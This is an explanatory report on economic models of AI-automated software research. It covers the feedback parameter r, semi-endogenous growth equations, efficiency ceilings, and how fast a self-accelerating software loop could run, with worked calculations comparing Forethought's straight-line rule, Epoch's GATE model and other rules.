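# How returns to AI software research fall as efficiency nears its ceiling, and how far a self-accelerating loop can run

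## What is the feedback parameter, and why must it fall?

Progress in artificial intelligence comes from using more computing power and from making better use of the computing power developers already have. The second source includes new training algorithms, new network designs, more useful training data, the tuning that follows the main training run, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts that turns a finished model into a working agent. Researchers who model AI progress call all of this "software". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the word for basically everything except raw hardware, and later researchers have mostly done the same.

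Software is usually measured by its efficiency, meaning how little computation it needs to produce a given result. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure efficiency as the inverse of the training computation that a model needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700, so software efficiency rose 700-fold by this measure. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer who kept the same chips for those seven years would have ended with 700 times as much effective compute, at least for that task. Because the gains are so large, people count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One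 OOM is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so a 700-fold gain is a little under 3 OOMs.

Human researchers produced most of those gains, but AI now does a growing share of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did all of this work, better software would supply more research labour on the same chips, and that labour would improve the software further. This cycle is the software-only loop. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that for today's AI to sustain such an acceleration, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least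 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, a point has corresponded to a gain of about 9%.

A loop in which AI improves AI software won't necessarily speed up, even if AI does all the work. Eth and Davidson show why with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18). The workforce doubles each time, but the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, then 3, then 4.5). The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many of them would fit into 8 months.

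The feedback parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. At r = 1, each doubling of software needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, and software grows at a steady exponential rate. Above 1 the loop accelerates, and below 1 it slows.

### The law of motion

The equation behind nearly all of this work comes from economics. Charles Jones published it in 1995, and it can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Economists call models of this type semi-endogenous: growth comes from research, but it dies away unless the research effort keeps growing. A convenient version for AI is the one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the work of a research organisation that studies the transition to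 advanced AI. Without the constants, which only set the units, it has three lines (∝ means "is proportional to"):

dS/dt ∝ R^λ × S^(1 − β)

R ∝ L^α × C^(1 − α)

L ∝ S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is its rate of improvement. R is research input, which combines L, researchers' thinking, with C, the computing power for their experiments. The exponent α (alpha) is the weight given to thinking, which Forethought sets at 0.5. The formula lets extra thinking make up for scarce experiments, with gradually diminishing returns, which a hard compute bottleneck would not allow.

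λ (lambda) stands for duplication of effort. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes chase the same idea, or wait on one another's results, so doubling the research input less than doubles the progress. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Forethought uses a λ of 0.6.

β (beta) is the fishing-out exponent, and it stands for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI. Stripping duplicated text out of web data was a cheap gain, and so was correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on, but researchers can make each such discovery only once. With β at 0.25, the value behind Forethought's median case, software that is sixteen times better improves at half the proportional rate for the same research input.

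The third line closes the loop. It holds once AI does all the research, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the number of researchers instead stayed constant, Jones's equation could not sustain even exponential growth, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Now keep C constant and substitute. Research input becomes proportional to S^α, so dS/dt is proportional to S^(αλ) × S^(1 − β). Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate of software, which is the natural meaning of "the pace of progress":

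growth rate ∝ S^(αλ − β) = S^(p − β)

Here p = αλ is the parallel-labour exponent. If a developer instantly doubles the research labour, the pace of progress is multiplied by 2^p. Forethought's values give p = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so doubling the labour makes progress only about 23% faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

Each doubling of software therefore does two things to the pace. The extra labour doubles it p times, and the scarcer ideas halve it β times. Whether the loop accelerates depends on which is larger, and the ratio of the two is the feedback parameter:

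r = p / β

This ratio matches the earlier definition of r in terms of cumulative labour. Rearranging the law of motion shows that S^β tracks the running total of research input, discounted for duplication. If labour grows at a steady rate n while compute stays constant, that total grows at rate pn, so software grows at rate pn/β, which is r times n. Cumulative labour grows at rate n, so software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative labour.

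We can measure r before AI does all the research by dividing the past growth rate of software by the past growth rate of the research labour that produced it. But experiment compute was growing too, and Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from those years may include gains that came from more hardware rather than from researchers. If so, r on fixed hardware would be lower.

Since β equals p/r, the exponent p − β equals p(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of software thus multiplies the pace by

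2^(p(1 − 1/r))

The sign of the exponent depends only on r, but its size also depends on p, and a lower p brings both the fizzle and the explosion closer to plain exponential growth. Eth and Davidson leave duplication and compute out of their illustrations, which amounts to setting p at 1. They find that with r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. With p at 0.3 it would take only 9% longer (own calculation from the formula). At r = 3, each of their doublings takes 63% as long as the one before, compared with 87% when p is 0.3.

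Estimates of r are uncertain. Forethought uses a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It starts from an estimate of 1.4 for the training efficiency of image-recognition systems, then raises it to account for gains in capability and lowers it because hardware would no longer be growing, among other adjustments. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. In two of the three, the 90% interval extends below 1.

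Tadepalli doubts that a single number for software is adequate, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher. Tadepalli separates efficiency from the range of tasks that AI can do, and estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration is self-sustaining in 49% of the simulated cases. An r slightly above 1 is therefore a fair value for a worked example, but on that analysis the loop is about as likely to accelerate as not.

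### What a constant r would imply

Suppose r never changes. Forethought's medians are p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. The paper assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, and that the first AI able to fully automate AI research would make software progress eight times faster. The first doubling would then take 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days. The calculations from here on are this report's own, using those inputs, because Forethought's model lets r fall.

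The exponent p(1 − 1/r) comes to 0.05. Each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.05, about 3.5%, so the next doubling takes 96.6% as long as the last. This acceleration is mild, since software has to double twenty times, a millionfold gain, before the pace doubles once. But the doubling times form a geometric series that shrinks by a constant factor, so their sum is finite. It equals 1/(1 − 2^(−0.05)), or about 29, times the first doubling time. The first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, so infinitely many doublings fit into 29 × 3/8, or about 11, months, after which software becomes infinite.

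| Doublings completed | Total gain in software | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 11.4 days |
| 20 | 6 OOMs | 5.5 | 5.7 days |
| 40 | 12 OOMs | 8.3 | 2.9 days |
| 60 | 18 OOMs | 9.6 | 1.4 days |
| 100 | 30 OOMs | 10.7 | 8.6 hours |
| 200 | 60 OOMs | 11.0 | 16 minutes |

*Own calculation: constant r = 1.2, p = 0.3, first doubling 3/8 of a month.*

Mathematicians call such a point a finite-time singularity. Tadepalli proves, for a model with the same law of motion, that the condition for lasting acceleration is also the condition for reaching infinity in finite time. Other inputs only change the date. Chan and colleagues leave compute out and take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and from a first doubling of 4.5 months they find that the pace has risen more than tenfold after about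 17 months. If their series continues, it reaches infinity at about 19 months (own calculation). But a λ above 1 would mean that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they get in one another's way, and both Ord and Tadepalli cap λ at 1, so the steep acceleration in that example deserves some suspicion.

### Where the constant-r model breaks

Nobody seems to believe what the model predicts for the eleventh month. Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the singularity as physicists often do, as a sign that something missing from the equations must become important before that date. The model may still describe the earlier part of the curve well. Many processes grow exponentially at first and later level off, and a constant r could likewise be about right for many OOMs. In the table, it could hold for the first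 12 OOMs and fail only in the last three months.

The equations include no limit on speed. Every trip round the loop takes time, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test the next system. Ord calls this the generation time and shows that if it cannot shrink below some minimum, software stays finite at every date, however much each trip adds. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware runs only so fast. A speed limit rules out the singularity, but if each trip still improves software by a constant proportion, growth settles into a very fast exponential and continues without bound.

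It ends because there is a ceiling, the highest software efficiency attainable on given hardware, which some authors call the effective limit. Eth and Davidson argue that the ceiling must exist because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite, though incredibly large, number of distinct algorithms. One of those algorithms (or several, tied) must be the best, and no research can improve on it. Forethought illustrates the ceiling with a basic calculator, which will never match the thinking of a top human expert, whatever program it runs. The finiteness argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how far away the ceiling is.

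In the loop, software efficiency stands for the amount of research labour that a fixed set of chips supplies, so an infinite value would mean unlimited labour from a finite machine. Ord observes that some other measures of ability can go to infinity without anything absurd happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%.

If there is a ceiling, r must be zero when software reaches it, because research labour can keep doubling but software can't improve any further. An r that starts at 1.2 must therefore fall, and if it falls continuously, it must pass through 1. The level of software at which that happens is the crossing point, where acceleration ends. Between the crossing point and the ceiling, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

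Forethought places the ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above the software of the first AI able to automate AI research fully. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that distance equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Forethought acknowledges that the range involves a fair amount of guesswork. An earlier research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), estimated about 13 OOMs from a somewhat different starting point.

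With r constant at 1.2, software would pass the low end of the 6-to-16 OOM range after 5.5 months and the high end after 9.3 (own calculation). The units do not quite match, because Forethought states the ceiling in training efficiency but measures software by the number of equally useful AI copies. It guesses that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software. Measured in software, the range becomes 12 to 32 OOMs, and software passes its two ends after 8.2 and 10.7 months. Either way, software in the constant-r model passes the ceiling before the singularity, as it would with any finite ceiling.

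Headroom is the remaining distance between current efficiency and the ceiling, and modellers measure it on a logarithmic scale. Software that started with 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of headroom and has used half of it is still about 300,000 times less efficient than the ceiling allows.

The ceiling determines r's final value but not the path r takes to reach it. Forethought allows that r might fall quickly while software is still far from its limits, or stay near its present value until software is within an order of magnitude of them. The paper's simulations use a path between those extremes, with r falling linearly in the logarithm of software efficiency.

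## How does the straight-line rule work?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's Forethought paper subtracts a constant from r each time software doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 40 doublings away and r starts at 1.2, each doubling lowers r by 0.03. Plotted against doublings of software, r falls in a straight line. Halfway to the ceiling, r is half its starting value, so another doubling of cumulative research labour produces half as many doublings of software as it did at the start.

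In the online discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson described the model as "literally four lines of code". Each pass through the lines covers one doubling of software:

next software = 2 × software

next time = time + doubling time

next doubling time = doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = r − r₀/D

r₀ is the value of r when AI first fully automates AI research, and D is the number of doublings between the software at that point and the ceiling. The first two lines only keep count. The third inverts the earlier formula for the pace of progress, because a 3% faster pace divides the doubling time by 1.03. The fourth line is the straight-line rule, and without it the code would reproduce the constant-r model.

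A user has to supply r₀, D, p and the length of the first doubling. That length only sets the time scale. If the first doubling takes half as long, so does every later one. It doesn't affect where acceleration ends, so most of what follows omits it.

### A few doublings by hand

This example uses Forethought's median values, r₀ = 1.2 and p = 0.3, with a first doubling of 3/8 of a month, or 11.4 days. If the ceiling is 11 OOMs away and those are OOMs of software, it is 36.5 doublings away. The paper's own conversion is more complicated, as explained below. The constant to subtract is then 1.2/36.5, or about 0.033.

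The first doubling takes 11.4 days. With r at 1.2, the exponent in the third line is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so the second doubling takes 96.6% as long, or 11.0 days. Then r drops to 1.167, the exponent becomes −0.043, and the third doubling takes 97.1% as long as the second. Another subtraction brings r to 1.134, and the fourth doubling takes 97.6% as long as the third. Each doubling is still faster than the last, but by less each time.

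| Doublings completed | Total gain in software | r | Length of the next doubling | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 OOMs | 1.17 | 11.0 days | 11 days |
| 2 | 0.6 OOMs | 1.13 | 10.7 days | 22 days |
| 3 | 0.9 OOMs | 1.10 | 10.4 days | 33 days |
| 7 | 2.1 OOMs | 0.97 | 10.0 days | 2.4 months |
| 18 | 5.4 OOMs | 0.61 | 18 days | 6.8 months |
| 27 | 8.1 OOMs | 0.31 | 5.3 months | 1.7 years |
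| 30 | 9.0 OOMs | 0.21 | 2.2 years | 4.0 years |

*Own calculation from the four lines of code: r₀ = 1.2, p = 0.3, D = 36.5.*

In this example, r falls below 1 just after the sixth doubling, a little over two months in. By then the doubling time has fallen only from 11.4 days to 10.0, a very modest acceleration. Software still gains about 7 of its 11 orders of magnitude in the first year, with roughly three-quarters of that gain coming after acceleration has ended. Most of the speed comes from the assumption that progress jumps to eight times its recent rate on the day AI takes over the research, and the feedback loop mainly keeps that rate from falling too soon.

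Progress through the last few orders of magnitude is very slow. After 30 doublings, with 2 orders of magnitude still to go, the next doubling takes more than two years. If r declines smoothly rather than in steps, software at these values keeps getting closer to the ceiling but never reaches it (own calculation). So the ceiling determines the slope of the line, but in practice progress stops some way below the ceiling.

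### The crossing point and the peak pace

We don't need to run the code to find where acceleration ends. After x doublings,

r = r₀ × (1 − x/D)

and r equals 1 when

x/D = 1 − 1/r₀

The left side is the share of the headroom that software has used up. This share depends only on r₀. Doubling the distance to the ceiling doubles the number of OOMs before the crossing point but leaves the share unchanged. The share is 17% for r₀ = 1.2 and 72% for r₀ = 3.6, the top of Forethought's range. If r₀ is below 1, as in the lower part of that range, progress slows from the start.

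Progress is fastest at the crossing point. To find out how fast, recall that each doubling multiplies the pace by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). Multiplying those factors together means adding up their exponents, and for many small steps the sum becomes an integral. After x doublings the pace, relative to the pace at the start, is

2^(pD[x/D + ln(1 − x/D)/r₀])

where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting x/D to 1 − 1/r₀ gives the peak:

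peak pace = 2^(pD[(1 − 1/r₀) − ln(r₀)/r₀]) × initial pace

| r₀ | Share of headroom used when acceleration ends | The same in OOMs, out of 11 | Peak pace, relative to the start | Share of headroom used when the pace is back to its initial level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.8 | 1.1 times | 31% |
| 1.7 | 41% | 4.5 | 2.1 times | 69% |
| 2.4 | 58% | 6.4 | 5 times | 88% |
| 3.6 | 72% | 7.9 | 16 times | 97% |

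*Own calculation: p = 0.3, D = 36.5.*

Raising r₀ from 1.2 to 2.4 increases the speed-up from barely noticeable to fivefold. When r₀ is slightly above 1, each doubling adds little speed, and there are few doublings before r falls below 1. Both the speed added per doubling and the number of doublings increase with r₀, so for values near 1 the exponent is roughly proportional to (r₀ − 1)². It therefore matters a great deal whether r₀ is 1.2 or 1.7, even though both are above 1 and the evidence can hardly distinguish them.

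The peak also depends on p and D, which multiply the whole exponent. Doubling either one squares the peak, so raising p to 0.6, the top of Forethought's range, turns the fivefold speed-up for r₀ = 2.4 into a 28-fold one. The last column depends only on r₀. With r₀ = 3.6, the pace of improvement doesn't fall back to its starting level until software has used 97% of its headroom and is a third of an OOM from the ceiling, whereas with r₀ = 1.2 it does so before a third of the headroom is used.

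Forethought also tests a version in which developers must retrain their AI from scratch for each new generation. If training runs always took the same time, they would soon limit the pace of progress, so Forethought assumes that training time must halve each time the pace doubles. Developers achieve this by using one doubling of software to speed up training instead of improving the AI. In a typical accelerating case, the pace then doubles after about six doublings of software instead of five. The crossing point doesn't move, because retraining weakens the acceleration without reversing it.

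### What the rule assumes about research

A straight line for r may look like a mild assumption. It looks less mild when we ask what must happen to the difficulty of research. The parameter r equals p/β, and the code keeps p fixed, so β has to account for the whole decline:

β = β₀/(1 − x/D)

With Forethought's medians, β starts at 0.25 and rises faster as software nears the ceiling, reaching 0.5 at the halfway point and 2.5 when a tenth of the headroom remains. At the start, doubling software efficiency makes new ideas harder to find, which slows the pace of progress by 16% for a given research input. The slowdown per doubling is 29% at the halfway point and 82% with a tenth of the headroom left (own calculation).

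An r of zero means that more labour no longer helps, but in the model progress stops at the ceiling only if β rises. If p fell instead, because extra researchers became useless without more chips for their experiments, r would also reach zero at the supposed ceiling, but software would keep improving. With p at zero and β still at 0.25, each doubling would take only 19% longer than the last, and software would pass the ceiling (own calculation).

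We can also express the rule in terms of effort, meaning all the research labour that has gone into software so far. By definition, each doubling of effort doubles software r times. If r is proportional to the remaining headroom, each doubling of effort removes a fixed percentage of that headroom. Solving the equation gives

remaining headroom = initial headroom × (effort/initial effort)^(−r₀/(D ln 2))

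where headroom is in OOMs or doublings, as usual. For the median case the exponent is −0.047, which is very small. Ten times the effort removes only about 10% of the headroom. Halving it, from 11 OOMs to 5.5, takes 2^21.1 times the initial effort, or roughly two million times. Halving it again takes another factor of two million. If r stayed at 1.2, the first 5.5 OOMs would take about 40,000 times the initial effort, so by the halfway point the straight line has made research some 60 times more expensive. A higher r₀ brings the cost down quickly: at 3.6, halving the headroom takes only about 130 times the effort (own calculations).

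No human field could increase its cumulative effort two-million-fold, but the loop might. When software is 5.5 OOMs better, the same chips supply about 300,000 times as much research labour. These figures are only approximate for the loop, because the definition of r in terms of cumulative labour is exact only when labour grows at a steady rate.

### How many doublings is a year of progress?

The code takes the distance to the ceiling in doublings, but Forethought states it as 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress. A footnote in the Forethought paper converts the years at four doublings a year, so the median of 11 years becomes 44 doublings.

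Four doublings a year is a sixteenfold gain, not a tenfold one. That rate matches the three-month doubling time the paper assumes for software, but the paper measures software in units of labour, meaning equally useful copies of the AI. Forethought estimates that training efficiency doubles only about every six months, so each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software.

The results use yet another kind of year, a year of overall AI progress. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of overall progress through software alone require six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. Ten years would require 80. But at four doublings a year, even the most distant ceiling in the range leaves room for only 64, so no simulation could produce ten years of progress. Some simulations do, so the footnote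 and the results cannot both describe the same calculation.

The online tool seems to measure the distance to the ceiling and the resulting progress in the same years. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the Forethought paper, set r₀ to 3.6 in the tool and found about a 60% chance of getting ten years of progress within one year. Finnveden noted that this is presumably the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years away, and 60% of the range from 6 to 16 years is above 10. If the tool does use the same years for both, a year is probably eight doublings, and the median ceiling is 88 doublings away.

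| How 11 OOMs, or 11 years, become doublings | D | Doublings before acceleration ends, r₀ = 1.2 | Peak pace, r₀ = 1.2 | Peak pace, r₀ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOMs of software, 3.3 doublings each | 36.5 | 6 | 1.1 times | 5 times |
| The footnote's four doublings a year | 44 | 7 | 1.1 times | 7 times |
| OOMs of training efficiency, each worth two OOMs of software | 73 | 12 | 1.3 times | 28 times |
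| Eight doublings of software a year | 88 | 15 | 1.3 times | 55 times |

*Own calculation: p = 0.3.*

The conversion doesn't change the share of headroom at which acceleration ends. It changes the peak only a little when r₀ is 1.2, but by a factor of ten when r₀ is 2.4. The calculations here use the first row, which keeps an OOM equal to 3.3 doublings throughout, so that this rule can be compared with others on the same headroom. Using it probably understates the acceleration in Forethought's own simulations, where r is also in labour units and one of the last two rows fits better.

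### How the rule sets its own starting value

The straight line does a second job in the paper, and it is easy to miss. It helps to determine r₀.

Forethought's estimate of r starts from 1.4, the research group Epoch AI's figure for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden double this to 2.8 because better training efficiency also yields more capable AI. The multiplier of 2 is a compromise, since small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Including improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, raises the estimate to about 4.

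The paper then lowers r twice to account for past growth in hardware. First, past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, which won't be true in a software-only loop, so the paper lowers r to 3. Second, they could look for algorithms that worked only on larger machines than anyone had used before, so each new scale of hardware brought its own easy discoveries. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which removes some of this effect, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch's estimate. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 lowers r to 1.7.

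The last step, from 1.7 to 1.2, uses the straight-line rule. Forethought observes that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the average field. It assumes that the ceiling is about 10 OOMs away and that r falls in a straight line to zero at that point, which is a drop of 0.17 per OOM. Epoch's estimates imply that algorithms for the main training run gain an OOM about every two years, or roughly 3 OOMs by 2030. Over those 3 OOMs, r falls by 0.51, to about 1.2.

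The r value of 1.2 is therefore partly a result of the rule. With r at 1.7, acceleration would continue through 41% of the headroom instead of 17%. The size of the reduction also depends on the guessed ceiling. If the ceiling were 6 OOMs away rather than 10, the same 3 OOMs of progress would bring r down to 0.85, and the loop would slow from the start. If it were 20 OOMs away, r would still be about 1.45. The break-even distance is 7.3 OOMs (own calculations). If the other steps are right but today's software is within 7 OOMs of its limits, the rule implies no acceleration by 2030.

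The distances also start from different points. The 10 OOMs in this step run from present software, but the paper's ceiling of 6 to 16 OOMs, with a median of 11, is measured from the first AI that can fully automate AI research, which comes later. Forethought accounts for this gap in a variant of the model that begins with present-day AI, setting r at 1.7 and the ceiling 14 OOMs away. On a straight line from there, r would be 1.34 after 3 OOMs instead of 1.2, and acceleration would last another 2.8 OOMs instead of 1.8 (own calculation). In the variant, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises from 17% to 32%. In the discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson attributes this more to undoing the earlier adjustments to r and the ceiling than to modelling the approach to full automation.

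The estimate of the ceiling rests on little evidence. In Forethought's paper, Davidson and Houlden compare the 10^28 operations that might train the first fully automated researcher with the roughly 10^24 that a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, which makes the brain 4 OOMs more efficient, or 2 to 6 allowing for error. They then list ways to improve on the brain and guess at the size of each gain. The largest would come from giving the brain more data for its size, since it has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in those 30 years, at one a second. If the rules for training language models efficiently applied to brains, correcting this imbalance could save 4 to 5 OOMs of computation, although they allow for 1 to 5. Better data and better learning algorithms add more. The upper guesses sum to 14 OOMs beyond the brain, which they cut to 10 because some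 of the gains may overlap.

A commenter on the Forethought paper asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should raise efficiency 3 to 30 times, and not 300 or 3 million times. Davidson conceded that this part of the estimate is "especially ungrounded" and that the uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the range used in the simulations.

Under a straight-line rule, an error in the estimated ceiling affects the crossing point in two ways. If the ceiling is more distant, r falls more slowly after full automation and has also fallen less beforehand. Forethought's simulations include only the first effect, since they draw r₀ and the ceiling from separate ranges. With r₀ fixed at 1.2, moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs beyond full automation moves the crossing point from 1.0 to 2.7 OOMs. If r instead starts at 1.7, 3 OOMs before full automation, and falls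 along the line, the same change moves the crossing point from 0.7 to 4.8 OOMs, a range more than twice as wide (own calculation).

### Why a straight line?

The straight line is a simple way to connect a positive r today with an r of zero at the ceiling. Forethought doesn't derive it from a theory of research or fit it to data, and warns that it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". For example, returns might collapse early if many of the remaining improvements require huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips cannot run.

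Davidson has since leaned towards the view that r falls earlier than the straight line implies. In a reply to Finnveden in the discussion of the Forethought paper, Davidson considered a case in which r is 4 and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away. The straight line would keep r above 1 for the first 11 OOMs (own calculation). Davidson thought there was a good chance that r would drop below 1 after only a few OOMs, and concluded that "my model is too aggressive". This objection applies mostly to high values of r₀. At the median of 1.2, the rule already ends acceleration within 2 OOMs, so a steeper early decline could remove little more than the roughly 12% that the loop adds to its initial pace.

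## What other rules do takeoff models use?

Under the straight-line rule, the ceiling makes research harder from the first doubling, even if the ceiling is 16 OOMs away. A modeller could instead assume that research is unaffected until software is close to the ceiling, or that most of the slowdown comes at the start. Most of these alternatives are formulas for the growth rate of software, so to compare them we need the r that each one implies at a given level of software, which we call the local r.

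Without a ceiling, a 1% gain in software changes the pace of progress by p − β percent. A ceiling subtracts a further amount from this, and the local r is p divided by the sum of β and that amount.

Headroom, h, is the natural logarithm of Smax/S, where Smax is the ceiling. One OOM of headroom adds about 2.3 to h, and a 1% gain in software always lowers h by about 0.01. The examples keep Forethought's medians of p = 0.3 and r₀ = 1.2, which give an initial β of 0.25. They put the ceiling 11 OOMs away, so h starts at 25.3. The local r formulas and the numbers in the examples are this report's own calculations.

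### A hard stop

The simplest alternative keeps r constant until software reaches the ceiling:

growth rate ∝ S^(p − β) below the ceiling, and 0 at the ceiling

r = p/β below the ceiling, and 0 at the ceiling

Anyone who quotes a single value of r and estimates the ceiling separately is using this rule, perhaps unintentionally. It means that each doubling is harder than the one before by the same factor until efficiency reaches the ceiling, where no further gains are possible. A loop that starts with r above 1 is therefore fastest just before it ends. In the example, the pace at the ceiling is about 3.5 times the initial pace.

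A hard stop can be realistic for a single algorithm. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points out that many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows, at least in how their running time grows with the size of the problem. Further research can't improve that growth rate. But AI software has many parts that are unlikely to reach their limits at the same time, so overall efficiency should level off more gradually. The hard stop is more useful as an upper bound, because if r starts at 1.2 and can only fall, no other rule lets the loop accelerate for longer.

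### Counting the computation that software wastes

Population biologists describe growth towards a limit with the logistic curve, which multiplies the growth rate by the unused share of the limit. Applied to software, this gives

growth rate ∝ S^(p − β) × (1 − S/Smax)

r = p/(β + 1/(e^h − 1))

The factor in brackets is the share of today's computation that perfect software would save. If today's software needs 1,000 operations for a task and the best possible software needs one, then S/Smax is 0.001 and the factor is 0.999. The rule assumes that as this share shrinks, research slows in proportion.

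Six OOMs below the ceiling, 99.9999% of the computation is wasted, and one OOM below it, 90% still is. The local r changes little for most of the way. It is still 1.20 with three OOMs left and 1.15 with two, then drops to 0.83 with one left. In practice this rule is close to the hard stop, except that r falls gradually near the ceiling instead of all at once.

The corner would come even later if r₀ were higher. At r₀ = 1.2, p exceeds β by only 0.05, so a small extra drag ends the acceleration.

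### GATE's ceiling function

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates a world economy in which a planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips, and research on hardware and software. Its equation for software is Jones's, with money in place of labour:

g = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is annual spending on software research, θ (theta) sets the scale, and φ (phi) does the work of β. This g is the growth rate that software would have if there were no ceiling. Equations 5 and 6 of the *GATE* paper then reduce it. For software they read:

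(dS/dt)/S = g × Λ(S)

Λ(S) = (log Smax − log S) / (log Smax − log S(0))

S(0) is software efficiency at the start of 2025. Λ is the share of the original headroom that remains, measured in OOMs. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. When software has used half of this headroom, a research budget produces half the growth it would without a ceiling. Hardware follows the same two equations, with its own ceiling.

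In GATE, better software lets AI do more of the economy's work rather than directly adding researchers. This raises output, so the planner can afford more research. Epoch prefers spending to labour as the research input because using it avoids tracking human and AI researchers separately. Epoch also argues that spending becomes the more relevant measure as research depends less on human labour.

To use the ceiling function in a software-only loop, we have to replace the spending term with the labour that the loop supplies, so that I^λ becomes S^p. Epoch doesn't take this step; it is this report's own. The denominator of Λ is a constant, which leaves

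growth rate ∝ S^(p − β) × h

A 1% gain in software reduces h by 0.01, which is 1/h percent of h. The ceiling therefore takes another 1/h percent off the pace, and

r = p/(β + 1/h)

With 11 OOMs left, 1/h is 0.04, which is small next to a β of 0.25. With one OOM left, 1/h is 0.43, so the ceiling adds more to the difficulty of research than ordinary fishing-out does. For a given β, r depends on how many OOMs remain, whereas under the straight-line rule it depends on the share of the headroom that software has used.

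The formula also creates a calibration problem. If β is 0.25, the loop starts with an r of 1.04, barely above 1, instead of 1.2, because the ceiling already adds its 0.04. But researchers estimate r from past progress, and if GATE's rule is right, the ceiling was already slowing that progress a little. Adding the ceiling's effect to their estimates would then count it twice. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.21 brings the initial r back to 1.2.

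GATE's own parameters have the same problem. Epoch starts from earlier work on computer vision, computer chess and other software, which found returns of about 1.25, and from a labour exponent of 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 1.25 gives a φ of 0.32. (The λ in the model is lower, at 0.14, because Epoch assumes that extra money buys much less than a proportional amount of extra research labour.) If we put p = 0.4 and β = 0.32 into the loop and add the ceiling function, the initial r depends on Smax:

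| Ceiling above 2025 software | Initial r |
|---|---|
| 1.7 OOMs (the low end of Epoch's range) | 0.70 |
| 4 OOMs (the default in the parameter table) | 0.93 |
| 5 OOMs (the default in the explanation below it) | 0.98 |
| 8 OOMs (the high end of the range) | 1.07 |

*Own calculation: r = 0.4/(0.32 + 1/h).*

With either default, a software-only loop would slow down from the start, even though one would expect it to accelerate with returns of 1.25. To accelerate at first, it would need a ceiling at least 5.4 OOMs away. Lowering φ to avoid the double counting would restore the returns of 1.25. These figures show how the equations behave and are not a forecast. Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the qualitative dynamics of automation and warns that the model's numerical predictions are much less reliable.

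Epoch calls the ceiling "highly speculative" and offers three rough ways to estimate it. One starts from a theorem about the smallest network that can fit a set of data smoothly. Applied to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the theorem suggests that developers could have trained a leading image classifier with about 10 orders of magnitude less computation. But the calculation in effect assumes training on only one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which is extremely optimistic.

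Another estimate compares the human brain's 10^24 operations, a figure Forethought also uses, with the 10^36 that Davidson once thought necessary to train human-level AI, a gap of 12 OOMs. The last estimate extends the trend since 2014, over which algorithms have gained about 4 OOMs in efficiency. Epoch thinks they will more likely than not gain another 4.

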